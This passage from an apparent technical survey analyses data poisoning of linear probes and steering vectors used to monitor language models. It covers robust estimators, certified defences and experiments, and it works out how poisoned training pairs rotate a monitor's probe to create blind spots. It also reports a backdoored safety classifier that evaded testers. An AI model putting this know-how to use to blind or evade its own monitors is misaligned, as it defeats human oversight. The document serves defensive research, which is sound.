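Trimming, which removes the training examples with the highest loss, fails when the poisoned examples have already rotated the probe towards themselves. The ten sideways vectors rotate a strongly penalised probe by 9 degrees, and the rotated probe scores them several times as high as ordinary positive examples. They then have the lowest losses in the training set, so trimming removes only clean examples.

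### Sever

Diakonikolas and colleagues' own defence, Sever, examines how each example pulls on the weights. For logistic regression the gradient of one example's loss is −qyx, where q is large if the probe fits the example badly. As with class means, a few examples can shift the result far only by creating a large variance in one direction, here among the gradients. Sever therefore applies the spectral filter to gradients instead of activations:

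1. Fit the probe to the remaining examples.
2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at the fitted weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each example by its squared component along it.
4. If the scores are small overall, stop and return the probe.
5. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the highest score, remove every example above it, and return to step 1.

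Sever's guarantee requires that, at every possible setting of the weights w, the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in any direction and their average lies within σ√ε of the true average gradient. Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns weights at which the gradient of the true average loss has norm at most of order σ√ε. The dimension does not appear in this bound. With an L2 penalty, the objective curves upwards at a rate of at least λ, so the returned weights are within order σ√ε/λ of the best ones.

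In the running example with a strong penalty, σ is about ½. Ten added vectors could then move w by about 0.035/λ, up to a constant factor, compared with 0.16/λ for the undefended probe. However, the example has too little data to meet the second condition, because the average gradient of 2,000 clean examples differs from the true average by about 0.7, which is 20 times σ√ε. A separate theorem for the hinge and logistic losses guarantees a loss within about ε^(1/4) of the minimum, given on the order of d/ε examples. At ε = 1%, ε^(1/4) is 0.32, nearly half the logistic loss of 0.69 for a probe that guesses.

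Sever did better in experiments than these bounds suggest. Diakonikolas and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 4,137 Enron emails with 5,116 features, so there were more dimensions than examples, as with many probes. They generated attacks with 96 settings and reported the worst result. With 1% poison, Sever's test error was at most 7.3%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the simpler defences and 3% without poison. On the drug-discovery data with 10% poison, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 for training on clean data.

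With 3% poison, Sever's worst error on the emails rose to 13.5%. The error stayed below 7% in 42 of 48 attacks, but in the other six, some poisoned emails were on the correct side of the fitted boundary and had no gradient. Sever could detect them only after it had removed other poison and refitted the classifier. A third round of removal reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six cases.

The team gave the defence some help in these experiments: they used the true amount of poison to decide how many examples to remove, and used clean data to choose the penalty. The attacks on the emails also came from an algorithm written to defeat earlier defences, so an attacker who plans around gradient filtering might do more damage.

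### Learning with malicious noise

Learning theorists have studied how much poisoned data any efficient method can withstand. The malicious noise model assumes that some linear boundary labels all clean examples correctly. Each time the learner requests an example, with probability η the adversary can replace it with any activation and label, knowing everything the learner has done so far. The learner must find a boundary whose error on clean data is at most a target α.

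If nothing is known about the clean data, no method can guarantee an error rate of α once the noise rate η exceeds α/(1 + α). For example, guaranteeing 1% error requires a noise rate below about 1%. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) describes how close efficient methods come to this limit under different assumptions.

| Assumption about the clean data | Noise rate that efficient methods tolerate |
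|---|---|
| None | order α/d |
| Every example at least γ from the boundary | order αγ√log(1/γ) |
| Log-concave and isotropic | order α |
| A margin γ, and a mixture of log-concave groups | a constant |

A distribution is log-concave if the logarithm of its density is a concave function. Such distributions, which include the normal and exponential, have a single peak and light tails. Without any assumption about the data, a target error α of 1% in 4,096 dimensions allows a noise rate of about 0.0002%, up to a constant factor. If the only assumption is a margin γ, measured after scaling activations to a length of about 1, methods that minimise a convex loss, such as logistic regression, can tolerate a noise rate of at most order αγ. A distance of 2 from the boundary for an activation of length 64 corresponds to γ = 0.03, so for the same target error this limit is about 0.03%, or less than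 one example in 2,000.

The last row is Shen's result. His method weights each example between 0 and 1 so that the weighted activations have a small variance in every direction, then minimises the weighted hinge loss. To see why this works, suppose the resulting boundary misclassified a clean text. Many clean examples would have similar scores, and each would pull the boundary towards the correct answer with a force of at least γ. The weights keep the combined pull of the poisoned examples too small to balance the pull of these clean examples. But all the pulls must balance at the minimum, so no such text exists.

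Shen proves the result only for noise rates up to 1/2³², about one example in four billion. His theorem requires about 48 trillion examples at d = 4,096, with a target error of 1% and a failure probability of 10%. It also requires every clean example to lie at least 85 standard deviations from the boundary. In the running example, the class means are only 2 standard deviations from the boundary and the classes overlap. Shen made little effort to improve the constants, but he says his approach cannot tolerate noise rates close to one half. His theorem shows that the tolerated rate need not shrink with the target error or the margin, but it gives no usable figure for a probe.

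*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (2025) extends tolerance of a constant rate of malicious noise to boundaries with only s nonzero weights. The number of examples needed grows as s² log⁵ d instead of roughly in proportion to the dimension d, which helps only if a probe can work with a few coordinates.

### A certificate for label flips

The guarantees so far concern average error and depend on how the clean data is distributed. A certificate instead applies to the prediction on a single input and requires no assumption about the distribution. It gives a number r such that changing up to r training examples would not alter that prediction. A developer can compute r from data that may already be poisoned. If the clean training set differs from that data in at most r examples, training on the clean set would have produced the same prediction.

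In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) derived certificates of this kind for linear classifiers on fixed features. They imagine flipping each training label at random with probability q, training a classifier on the result, and repeating this many times. The prediction for an input is the label that most of these classifiers assign. Since the procedure already tolerates many random flips, a few deliberate ones should make little difference when the majority is large.

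To make this precise, take two sets of labels that differ in r places and add the random flips to both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart, is then

r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)

If a share p of the classifiers vote for the winner under the original labels, a general result says that the winner stays the same as long as this divergence is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)). Solving for r gives the certificate:

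r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)]

With q = 0.1, the losing share of the vote, 1 − p, must be about 34 times smaller for each additional flip certified. Certifying 23 flips requires a share below about 10⁻³⁵, which is too small to establish by training classifiers and counting their votes.

Least squares provides a way round this. With labels of 0 and 1, a ridge probe gives a new activation x the score

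w·x = Σᵢ aᵢyᵢ, where a = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

and predicts the positive class if the score is at least ½. The coefficients aᵢ do not depend on the labels, so the score is a weighted sum of independent random labels ỹᵢ. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the tails of such sums, then gives

P(score ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) × Πᵢ E[e^(−t aᵢỹᵢ)]

for every t > 0. It holds because e^(t(½ − score)) is at least 1 whenever the score is at most ½, so the probability of that event cannot exceed the average of this quantity, and the average factorises because the flips are independent. A computer finds the t that makes the bound smallest and inserts the resulting p into the formula for r. The method involves no sampling and takes little longer than ordinary prediction.

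Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the method on images and film reviews. For the dog-and-fish task, they took features from an image network trained without dogs or fish. A simple attack on an undefended classifier could change more than 99% of test predictions, flipping at most 23 training labels for each prediction. For 81.3% of test images, the certified classifier's prediction was correct and would provably remain correct under any 23 flips (1.3% of the labels). For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, they used 128 features learned without labels. Certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips and stayed above chance up to 427.

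Obtaining the certificate reduced clean accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5% on the digits 1 and 7, using features from a network trained on the other eight digits. On all ten digits, with much cruder features, Levine and Feizi (2020) reported clean accuracy below 60% in *Deep Partition Aggregation*.

The certificate suits a probe in one respect, because the monitored model fixes the activations before anyone labels them. But it covers only label flips. The coefficients aᵢ depend on every training activation, and the proof assumes those activations stay fixed, so the certificate does not cover added or edited activations. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that it also protects against altered inputs, since changing an input to mismatch its label resembles changing the label, but the proof does not establish this. The certificate also does not cover changes to the probe direction that leave the prediction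 on the certified input the same.

### Counting the flips exactly

The smoothing certificate gives a lower limit on the number of flips, and the true number may be much higher. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) finds the exact number for very wide neural networks by solving a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such programs can take exponential time, and this one is practical only for small training sets. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a strong penalty removes this difficulty.

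Their argument applies to an SVM, whose weight vector is a weighted sum of the training examples. If the penalty is strong enough, every example gets the same weight whatever the labels are. For a linear SVM without b, the prediction is then the sign of

Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

With balanced classes, this is again the difference-of-means probe. Flipping label i reverses the sign of one term. The attacker does best by flipping the labels that contribute most to the current answer, and the number of flips needed to change that answer gives the exact certificate.

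For a typical positive text in the running example, the sum is about 8,000. The individual terms average only 4 but have a standard deviation of 64, so a few of them are very large. Flipping the labels of the 24 examples with the largest terms, out of 2,000, changes the text's classification, so the certificate covers up to 23 flips. Label flips can change the classification of a single text even when they barely turn the direction. Relabelling 53 well-chosen examples earlier turned it by only about 3 degrees, but a turn of less than 2 degrees is enough to put this text on the other side of the boundary, because the text lies 64 from the midpoint between the classes and only 2 from the boundary.

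Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10 with features learned without labels, and still certified some test images against 1,000 flipped training labels (2% of the total). The same approach works for kernel ridge regression, which includes ordinary ridge regression, if the products xᵢ·x are replaced with the coefficients aᵢ above. They report that the strong penalty reduced clean accuracy only slightly.

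Gupta and colleagues measure robustness, independently of the training method, as the smallest number of label changes that would let some linear classifier fit the whole training set and also give the attacker's chosen answer. For one handwritten 0, changing two of 1,404 labels was enough for such a classifier to label it a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit on this number ranged from 1% to 31% of the training labels, but many of the lower limits were zero or close to it. On film reviews represented by 768 features from the language model BERT, the average upper limit was 1,142 of 6,920 labels and the average lower limit was 0.

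This count is useless for a probe with more dimensions than examples. When the activations are linearly independent, some linear classifier fits every clean label and still misclassifies the chosen text, so the count is zero. A useful count for such a probe must depend on which of the many possible classifiers training produces.

### Voting among probes trained on separate data

Levine and Feizi's method also covers added and removed examples. The developer divides the training set into k non-overlapping parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed function of each example's content determines which part it goes in, so adding or removing one example changes one part and at most one vote.

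Suppose 51 probes vote 40 to 11 to flag a text. If 14 of the 40 switched sides, the vote would be 26 to 25 and the text would still be flagged, but one more switch would reverse the result. The margin therefore covers 14 added or removed examples. Replacing an example removes one and adds another, possibly in a different part, so the margin covers only seven replacements. A label flip also counts as two changes, unless the developer ignores labels when assigning examples to parts, in which case the margin covers 14 flips.

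The certificate makes no assumption about the poisoned activations, which can have any length. It also covers backdoors if the trigger would not work on probes trained without poison, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. Again, it applies only to the answer on one text. An attacker could change the directions of several of the 51 probes without affecting the vote on that text.

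No step in training a probe can use data from another probe's part of the training set. Levine and Feizi built on existing code that scaled inputs using statistics from the whole training set, and they corrected it to use each part's own statistics. For a probe, subtracting the mean activation of the full training set would let one very long poisoned vector affect all 51 probes. Tuning every probe's penalty or threshold on a shared dataset that the attacker can poison would create the same problem.

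Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 show the loss in accuracy. The last column gives the number of changes that can be made to the training data while half the test images keep their correct label.

| Attack covered | Classifiers | Clean accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added or removed images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Added or removed images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Label flips | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
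| Label flips | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| Label flips | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

The classifiers used against added images were deep networks, each trained only on its own small share of the photographs. The classifiers used against label flips were linear and shared features learned from all the photographs without labels. Probes resemble the linear classifiers, and their activations come from a model that the probe's training data does not affect. A developer could therefore probably match the higher label-flip accuracies against added examples too, as long as the attacker has not tampered with the monitored model. Levine and Feizi did not test linear classifiers with shared features against added examples.

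In the running example, each of the 51 difference-of-means probes would learn from about 39 activations and classify only 65% of texts correctly. Their majority vote would be correct for about 93% of texts, compared with 95% for one probe trained on all the data. A typical positive text would receive about 33 votes to 18, so its classification would not change if up to seven training examples were added or removed. Running 51 copies of the all-layer probe described earlier would take about 19 million operations per token, compared with eight billion for a small language model.

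Splitting the training data among many probes works less well for rare kinds of text. If a developer divided the Gemini training set among 51 probes at random, about 23 of the probes would get none of its 41 multi-turn attacks.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by using each example to train several of the voting classifiers, assigned in a planned pattern. Wang and colleagues show that, if the lethal dose conjecture is true, voting with the most data-efficient classifiers is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

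Mohgaonkar and colleagues question the need for so many voters. The standard certificate assumes that a single flip can reverse any classifier's vote. They instead compute how many flips it takes to reverse each vote, and from that the fewest needed to overturn the majority. On CIFAR-10 with strongly penalised ridge regression, ten voters withstood a median of 219 flips and 1,000 voters withstood 173. On handwritten digits, 12 voters withstood 356 and 1,200 withstood 82. A single classifier trained on all the data often did better still. In the running example, too, a single probe tolerates 23 flips on a typical text, while the vote of 51 tolerates seven.

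Voting sometimes does better than a single classifier. Levine and Feizi used a specialised form of voting to certify 95.5% of images of the digits 1 and 7 against 5,952 label flips, 46% of the labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that, on a task small enough for both methods, its partition-based method came close to Sabanayagam and colleagues' exact certificate when 5% of labels were wrong and beat it at 10%. The single classifier's advantage in Mohgaonkar and colleagues' work is limited to label flips. Adding one training vector of unlimited length can still ruin a single classifier, but it changes at most one vote in a voting scheme.

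### Bounding the weights

Researchers who use a probe direction to explain or steer a model need a limit on w itself. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) follow training step by step and keep an interval for each weight that contains every value poisoned training could have produced. At each step, they compute the range of gradients each example could have, given the current intervals and the changes the attacker may make to that example. They then widen the intervals to cover the worst possible choice of poisoned examples. The final intervals give limits on the direction, the overall accuracy and the success of a backdoor. To cover added examples of any length, the developer must cap the size of each example's gradient during training.

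The intervals can be very loose because they allow for a different worst set of poisoned examples at each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set. Even the tightest valid intervals would exaggerate the shift in w. If poison can move w by at most D in any direction, each weight's interval has to extend D both ways, and in 4,096 dimensions the corners of the resulting box are 64D from its center. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the bounds can become uninformative after a few training steps, especially with more than two classes.

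The earlier bound of 2εR/λ for replaced examples certifies the direction of a penalised logistic probe. It holds between any two training sets that differ in a fraction ε of their examples, so a developer can apply it without knowing which set is clean. In the strongly penalised running example, ten replaced examples can turn the probe by at most about 40 degrees. For the bound to hold, the developer has to shorten or discard activations longer than the maximum length R.

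## Experiments on the representations of real models

The calculations so far assume normally distributed activations, which real models do not produce. Most poisoning experiments on real representations have targeted two methods related to monitoring probes, concept activation vectors in image models and steering vectors in language models. No published experiment appears to have poisoned the training data of a linear probe used as a monitor and then counted the attacks the probe missed, so conclusions about monitors have to rest on experiments with these related methods.

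### Altered concept images

Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked a method called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It estimates how much a concept such as stripes matters when an image classifier decides that a picture shows a zebra. The user collects pictures of the concept and some unrelated pictures, then trains a linear probe to separate their activations at one layer. If v is the probe direction and g is the gradient of the classifier's zebra output with respect to a picture's activation, the sensitivity of that picture is

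g·v

A positive value means that moving the activation towards "striped" increases the classifier's confidence in the label "zebra". Brown and Kvinge average this value over all pictures the classifier labels as zebras.

The attacker can edit the concept pictures and has a copy of the classifier or of a similar one. The attacker computes the mean activation of 1,000 unrelated pictures, then searches for pixel changes that bring each concept picture's activation as close as possible to that mean. No pixel may change by more than about 3% of its range. The attacker doesn't change the labels or the unrelated pictures in the training set. The 40 striped pictures still look striped to a person, but their activations no longer represent stripes well.

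Before the attack, the scores for stripes ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across four layers of the classifier InceptionV1. Afterwards they ranged from 0.17 to 0.44, even when the attacker had optimised the pictures for a layer other than the one the user analysed. Each score is an average over 70 sets of unrelated pictures, so the drop does not depend on the choice of one particular set. Pictures altered with InceptionV1 also lowered the scores in two classifiers of different design, at all but one of the layers tested.

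A targeted version of the attack moves the activations towards a second concept. Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis so that corgis seemed important for recognising honeycombs. The same technique also worked against a second explanation method that relies on a linear probe. Visualising the learned direction did not expose the attack, because the generated images still resembled the original concept, apart from odd colours.

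This attacker changes every positive example, and no robust mean estimator can withstand 100% contamination of the positive class. The experiment therefore applies to an attacker who controls a whole concept dataset, such as the host of a collection that many researchers download. It does not estimate the damage from altering 1% of the pictures. Even without an attacker, random noise added to the concept pictures lowered the score at one layer from 0.90 to 0.62, though it had little effect at two other layers.

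### The choice of comparison examples

A concept activation vector depends on the comparison examples as much as on the concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues point out that the choice of comparison examples is rather arbitrary and that earlier work largely overlooked this choice. In one of their experiments, the concept is the colour blue and the comparison examples are pure noise.

To explore the worst case, they used ResNet-18, an image classifier, and three classes of small photographs. For each class they chose a sign, then minimised a smoothed count of the sensitivities with that sign. Two different choices of signs gave different distributions of sensitivities, and so different explanations of the same classifier. The attack works only in activation space, so it shows that a manipulated vector can support a false explanation but does not produce pictures that would lead a user to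 that vector.

In a monitor, the comparison examples are the harmless texts. If a developer takes attack prompts from security experts and harmless prompts from a shopping service, the probe will partly learn to tell writing about security from writing about shopping. An attacker who can influence which harmless texts enter the training set could exploit this without any wrong labels or unusual activations, although nobody has measured how well that would work.

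### Corrupted steering data

Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted the training data of steering vectors in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. They studied six behaviours: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, showing a survival instinct, and resisting correction (incorrigibility).

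Each behaviour had 1,000 pairs of examples. The two examples in a pair contain the same question, but only one has an answer that shows the behaviour. The team computed the steering vector from 800 pairs and added a multiple α of it to the model's activations while the model answered the 200 remaining questions. They mainly measured how strongly the model favoured the answer showing the behaviour, using the raw scores it gave to the two options. They tuned α on the clean vector and kept it fixed when they corrupted the data. They averaged each result over three runs.

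In a preliminary test, Anderson and colleagues edited activations directly. They placed a cluster making up 30% of the data in a random direction, far enough out to turn the steering vector by a chosen angle. Steering weakened as the angle grew, but results varied widely between runs. Moderate turns often did little harm, and in some cases a turned vector steered better than the clean one. They conclude that steering works within a cone of directions around the clean vector.

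The main experiments instead changed the texts in up to 40% of the pairs. Random corruption replaced both answers with strings of random characters. Mislabelling swapped the two answers. Coordinated corruption replaced the pair with one written for another of the six behaviours.

A short calculation predicts what each kind should do to the clean vector w, leaving out sampling error. Random strings add the same average activation to both class means, so they cancel in the difference. A swapped pair contributes −w on average, and a pair for another behaviour contributes that behaviour's own steering vector, v. If a fraction ε of the pairs is corrupt, the new vector is

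random: (1 − ε)w

mislabelled: (1 − 2ε)w

coordinated: (1 − ε)w + εv

Random and mislabelled pairs only shorten the vector, while coordinated pairs can also change its direction. At ε = 40%, the vector keeps 60% of its length under random corruption and 20% under mislabelling.

The measurements followed this pattern. Random corruption left the direction almost unchanged, shortened the vector somewhat, and had little effect on steering for most behaviours, even at 40%. Mislabelling also left the direction nearly unchanged, but it shortened the vector much more and weakened steering considerably when it affected more than 20% of the pairs. According to the formulas, 20% mislabelling and 40% random corruption shorten the vector equally, which may explain why neither weakened steering much. A developer who retuned α after computing the corrupted vector would recover most of the loss.

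### Inserting a second behaviour

Coordinated corruption had the strongest effect, which depended on the angle between the two steering vectors. Anderson and colleagues measured this angle by its cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine is hard to predict from the names of the behaviours. Incorrigibility and power-seeking sound related, but their vectors in the Llama model had a cosine of −0.57, while those for power-seeking and coordinating with other AIs had a cosine of 0.80.

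When the vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions, the corrupted data weakened the intended behaviour and strengthened the injected one. One such combination, with a cosine of −0.67, injected incorrigibility into the data for coordinating with other AIs. If both vectors have the same length, the formula for coordinated corruption gives a turn of 13 degrees at ε = 20% and 42 degrees at 40%. The clean vector's component along the incorrigibility direction is −0.67 times its length, so adding the vector should make the model less incorrigible. At 40% corruption this component is almost exactly zero, and the vector no longer suppresses incorrigibility.

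When the vectors were similar, the changes were smaller and less regular. For a cosine of 0.80, the formula gives a turn of only 15 degrees at 40% corruption. In several of these combinations, the corrupted data improved steering towards the intended behaviour but still biased the model towards the injected one. The two larger models also showed exceptions, in which some injected data weakened the intended behaviour without strengthening the injected one.

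Anderson and colleagues found that steering was robust to corruption of up to 10–20% of the pairs but could change dramatically above that. They warn that a second behaviour may go unnoticed because steering still affects the intended one. A general test of ability would not reveal it either, since steering with corrupted vectors hardly changed the models' scores on 100 multiple-choice questions covering many subjects. The results were noisier but broadly agreed when a language model judged free-form answers instead of the usual two options.

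These experiments used ordinary examples of other behaviours as poison. The team did not search for the texts that would do the most damage, so a determined attacker might need fewer than 20% of the pairs.

### Which estimators helped

The Lee–Valiant estimator, which limits the influence of points far from a preliminary centre, was the only robust method that helped consistently. With up to 30% random corruption, its results were indistinguishable from those obtained using only the clean examples. With mislabelled data, it nearly restored clean steering except at 40% corruption. It did so mainly by correcting the vector's length, while the direction stayed about as far off as without a defence. When the injected behaviour opposed the intended one, the estimator removed most of the corruption's effect on both behaviours. It made almost no difference when the data was clean.

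The estimator was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. When power-seeking examples were injected into the wealth-seeking data, the estimator treated genuine wealth-seeking examples as outliers, so its vector was closer to power-seeking than the vector computed without the defence. For most pairs of similar behaviours, the estimator still reduced the effect on the injected behaviour, but it often somewhat weakened the effect on the intended one too.

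Most of the alternatives gave almost no protection. Median of means, coordinate-wise pruning and quantum entropy scoring usually produced about the same steering as the ordinary mean, and quantum entropy scoring often found no outliers. Anderson and colleagues think this is mainly because the activations do not fit the methods' assumptions.

They also tried subtracting the two activations in each pair first and then taking a robust mean of the 800 differences. The order of these steps makes no difference with the ordinary mean, but with a robust mean the paired version usually removed less of the corruption.

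The success of Lee–Valiant may depend on the kind of poison. It removes points based on their distance from a centre, so the corrupted activations it removed must have been farther out than most of the genuine ones. In the simulations described earlier, it failed when the poison was at a typical distance, and Anderson and colleagues did not design texts to produce activations at that distance.

The team repeated the mislabelling and opposing-behaviour experiments with more data, using 8,068 training examples per behaviour. The results varied less between runs, but the same percentages of corruption still had meaningful effects, and Lee–Valiant removed only part of them. This is expected from the formulas above, since they contain the fraction ε but not the number of pairs.

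### Robust means of real activations

Anderson and Phillips had earlier tested the estimators without steering a model. They were interested in datasets with few examples per dimension, as is usual for probes. The table gives the estimators' errors on artificial, normally distributed data with 500 dimensions and 10% contamination. Error is the distance between the estimate and the true mean, and the last row gives the calculated error for the clean examples alone.

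| Estimator | 500 examples | 200 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Filter, adjusted threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, adjusted threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Clean examples only | 1.05 | 1.67 |

With their original thresholds, both methods did far worse than no defence. In samples this small, even clean data exceeds the permitted variance, so the methods keep deleting points until hardly any remain. An error of 21 is about what one would get by using a single example as the estimate of the mean. With thresholds adjusted for the sample size, both methods removed nearly all the damage, even with 200 examples.

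On clean normal data, no estimator clearly beat the ordinary mean. The adjusted filter and quantum entropy scoring roughly matched it, so using them sacrifices little performance if no attack occurs. Lee–Valiant and trimming did worse as the suspected contamination τ rose, because both always remove a fraction of the data determined by τ.

Results barely changed when the clean data followed a Laplace or Poisson distribution instead of a normal distribution. When the clean data formed three separate clusters, the filter did considerably worse at high contamination, perhaps because it removed a whole genuine cluster. A probe's positive class could easily have this structure. The Gemini training set, for instance, combined short attack prompts with a few attacks spread over several turns.

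Anderson and Phillips then experimented on four small language models, whose activations have 384 to 768 dimensions. They collected 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and 400 in which it means a subject of study, and recorded the last-layer activation of the word in each. The task was to estimate the mean of the farmland activations when up to 45% of a sample of 400 came from the other meaning.

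Quantum entropy scoring gave estimates close to the mean of the uncorrupted examples in all four models. A simplified version of Lee–Valiant did about as well in three of them, and median of means clearly improved on the ordinary mean. The filter failed badly in every model, even with its adjusted threshold. It was also significantly worse than the ordinary mean when there was no corruption and all the sentences used the same meaning, so using it as a precaution would make a clean estimate worse.

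Quantum entropy scoring worked here only with an extra rule that stopped the procedure once it had removed more than 2τ of the data, even if the variance was still above the threshold. Without this rule, it too did worse than the ordinary mean. The rule almost never took effect on the artificial normal data, so simulations would not have revealed the need for it.

Two further tests used other kinds of representation. The first used 1,000 activations from an image network, with 2,048 dimensions, representing cats and contaminated with pictures of dogs. The second used 100 word vectors, with 300 dimensions, representing pleasant words and contaminated with unpleasant ones. Quantum entropy scoring with the stopping rule did noticeably better than the ordinary mean in both tests and nearly matched the clean mean for the images. Lee–Valiant had a much smaller advantage than it had on "field",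 and the filter again did badly. Even when the image data had many more examples than dimensions, only quantum entropy scoring and median of means significantly improved on the ordinary mean.

The two studies, which share the authors Cullen Anderson and Jeff Phillips, ranked the estimators differently. Quantum entropy scoring was the best method for word meanings and images but nearly useless for steering data, where Lee–Valiant was the best. A developer therefore cannot choose an estimator based on results from someone else's representations, let alone results from normal data.

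### From steering to monitoring

Monitoring probes can be trained on the same kind of data as steering vectors, as in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025).

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* trains its deception probes on pairs of texts that instruct a model to act honestly or dishonestly. The probes use logistic regression with a strong penalty, which brings their direction closer to the difference of means. Zou and colleagues published the text pairs in 2023, in work that steering researchers also build on, so anyone who corrupted such a collection could affect both monitors and steering vectors.

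The same corrupted vector can affect monitoring and steering differently, because a monitor's decisions do not depend on the vector's length. If w shrinks to a fifth of its length, all the scores shrink too, and a developer who sets the threshold on clean harmless texts flags the same texts as before. But rotating w makes a monitor lose many detections at a low false-positive rate, as calculated earlier, so monitoring is more sensitive to rotation than steering, which works within a cone of directions.

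The table applies the three formulas to the running example, where the class means are 4 apart and the variance is 1 in every direction. It assumes the injected concept's vector has the same length as the clean one and leaves out sampling error.

| Corrupted pairs | Length along the clean direction | Turn | Attacks missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0° | 18% |
| 40% random | 60% | 0° | 18% |
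| 40% mislabelled | 20% | 0° | 18% |
| 20% opposing concept (cosine −0.67) | 67% | 13° | 21% |
| 40% opposing concept (cosine −0.67) | 33% | 42° | 54% |
| 40% unrelated concept (cosine 0) | 60% | 34° | 41% |
| 40% similar concept (cosine 0.80) | 92% | 15° | 22% |

AUROC, a common summary statistic, would show little of this damage. When 40% of the pairs come from an opposing concept, AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.983, while the share of missed attacks triples. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure when it tests deception probes on eight writing styles, including pirate talk and formal academic prose. Those tests do not measure poisoning, because they change the texts given to a trained probe and leave its training labels intact.

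Mislabelling is harmless in the table only because the calculation omits sampling error. With 1,000 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, that error has a length of about 2.9, and it does not shrink when the wrong labels shorten the true difference from 4 to 0.8. The probe then misses 98% of attacks, compared with 44% for a probe trained on the same number of correctly labelled examples. In the steering data, mislabelling barely changed the direction, which suggests that sampling error was much smaller there. Mislabelling might change the direction more in a monitor trained on fewer or more varied examples.

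The second behaviour in the steering experiments corresponds to a blind spot in a monitor. Suppose an attacker replaces 20% of the pairs with pairs about an unrelated concept, in which the texts labelled harmless contain the concept and those labelled harmful lack it. The concept then lowers the probe's score. In the running example, the poisoned probe misses 21% of ordinary attacks, compared with 18% for a clean probe. If an attack also contains the concept, and this moves its activation by 4 along the concept's direction, the probe misses it 57% of the time. An evaluation that used only ordinary attacks would show little sign of this weakness.

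Most outsiders would find it difficult to replace 20% of a monitor's training data, which is 635 examples in the Gemini training set, though a faulty labelling model could affect that many. When 2% of the pairs are replaced, the probe in this example misses only about 20% of the attacks that contain the concept. The ten vectors that turned the running example's probe by 9 degrees made up just 1% of one class, but each lay at a distance of 64 from the class mean, all in the same direction. No experiment has established how closely an attacker can approximate such activations by writing texts.

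The closest direct test of a poisoned monitor used a fine-tuned language model as the safety classifier rather than a linear probe. Bowers and colleagues planted a backdoor in this classifier with a small number of poisoned examples, and the number needed did not depend on the size of the training set. According to a summary published by Anthropic (2026), the backdoor tended to make the classifier easier to fool in general, which could have alerted testers. This side effect became much smaller when the researchers added prompt injections, or altered versions of the trigger phrase, to some correctly labelled training examples. They judged that an insider could then probably poison the data without the company's testers noticing. A linear probe can learn to distinguish a trigger from its near-copies this precisely only if the monitored model already represents them differently, so the findings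 on the number of examples and the ease of concealment do not directly apply to probes.

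## Where the guarantees fail on learned representations

The guarantees for robust mean estimators assume that the clean data has far more examples than dimensions, has the same known variance in every direction, and forms a single group. Activations rarely meet these conditions. The guarantees also limit only the distance between the estimated and true class means, and a probe can miss many attacks even when that distance is small.

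### Fewer examples than dimensions

A filter looks for poison by comparing the largest variance in the data with the largest variance that clean data would have. In the running example, each class has 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and a true variance of 1 in every direction, but the variance in the sample is much higher in some directions. Take the direction from the class mean to any one clean activation. This activation lies 64 from the mean, so it alone adds 64²/1,000 = 4.1 to the sample variance along that direction, and the other 999 add about 1. The direction of greatest variance partly lines up with many activations at once. For normal data, the variance there is close to

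(1 + √(d/n))² = (1 + √4.096)² ≈ 9.1

The standard threshold on the largest variance is 1.14 for 1% poison. Clean data exceeds this threshold unless a class has at least about 920,000 examples, so the filter flags it as poisoned. Removing points raises the largest variance further, to 15 when 500 activations remain and to 55 when 100 remain. The filter therefore keeps removing points until hardly any are left, as it did in Anderson and Phillips's simulations.

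Their corrected threshold is

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²

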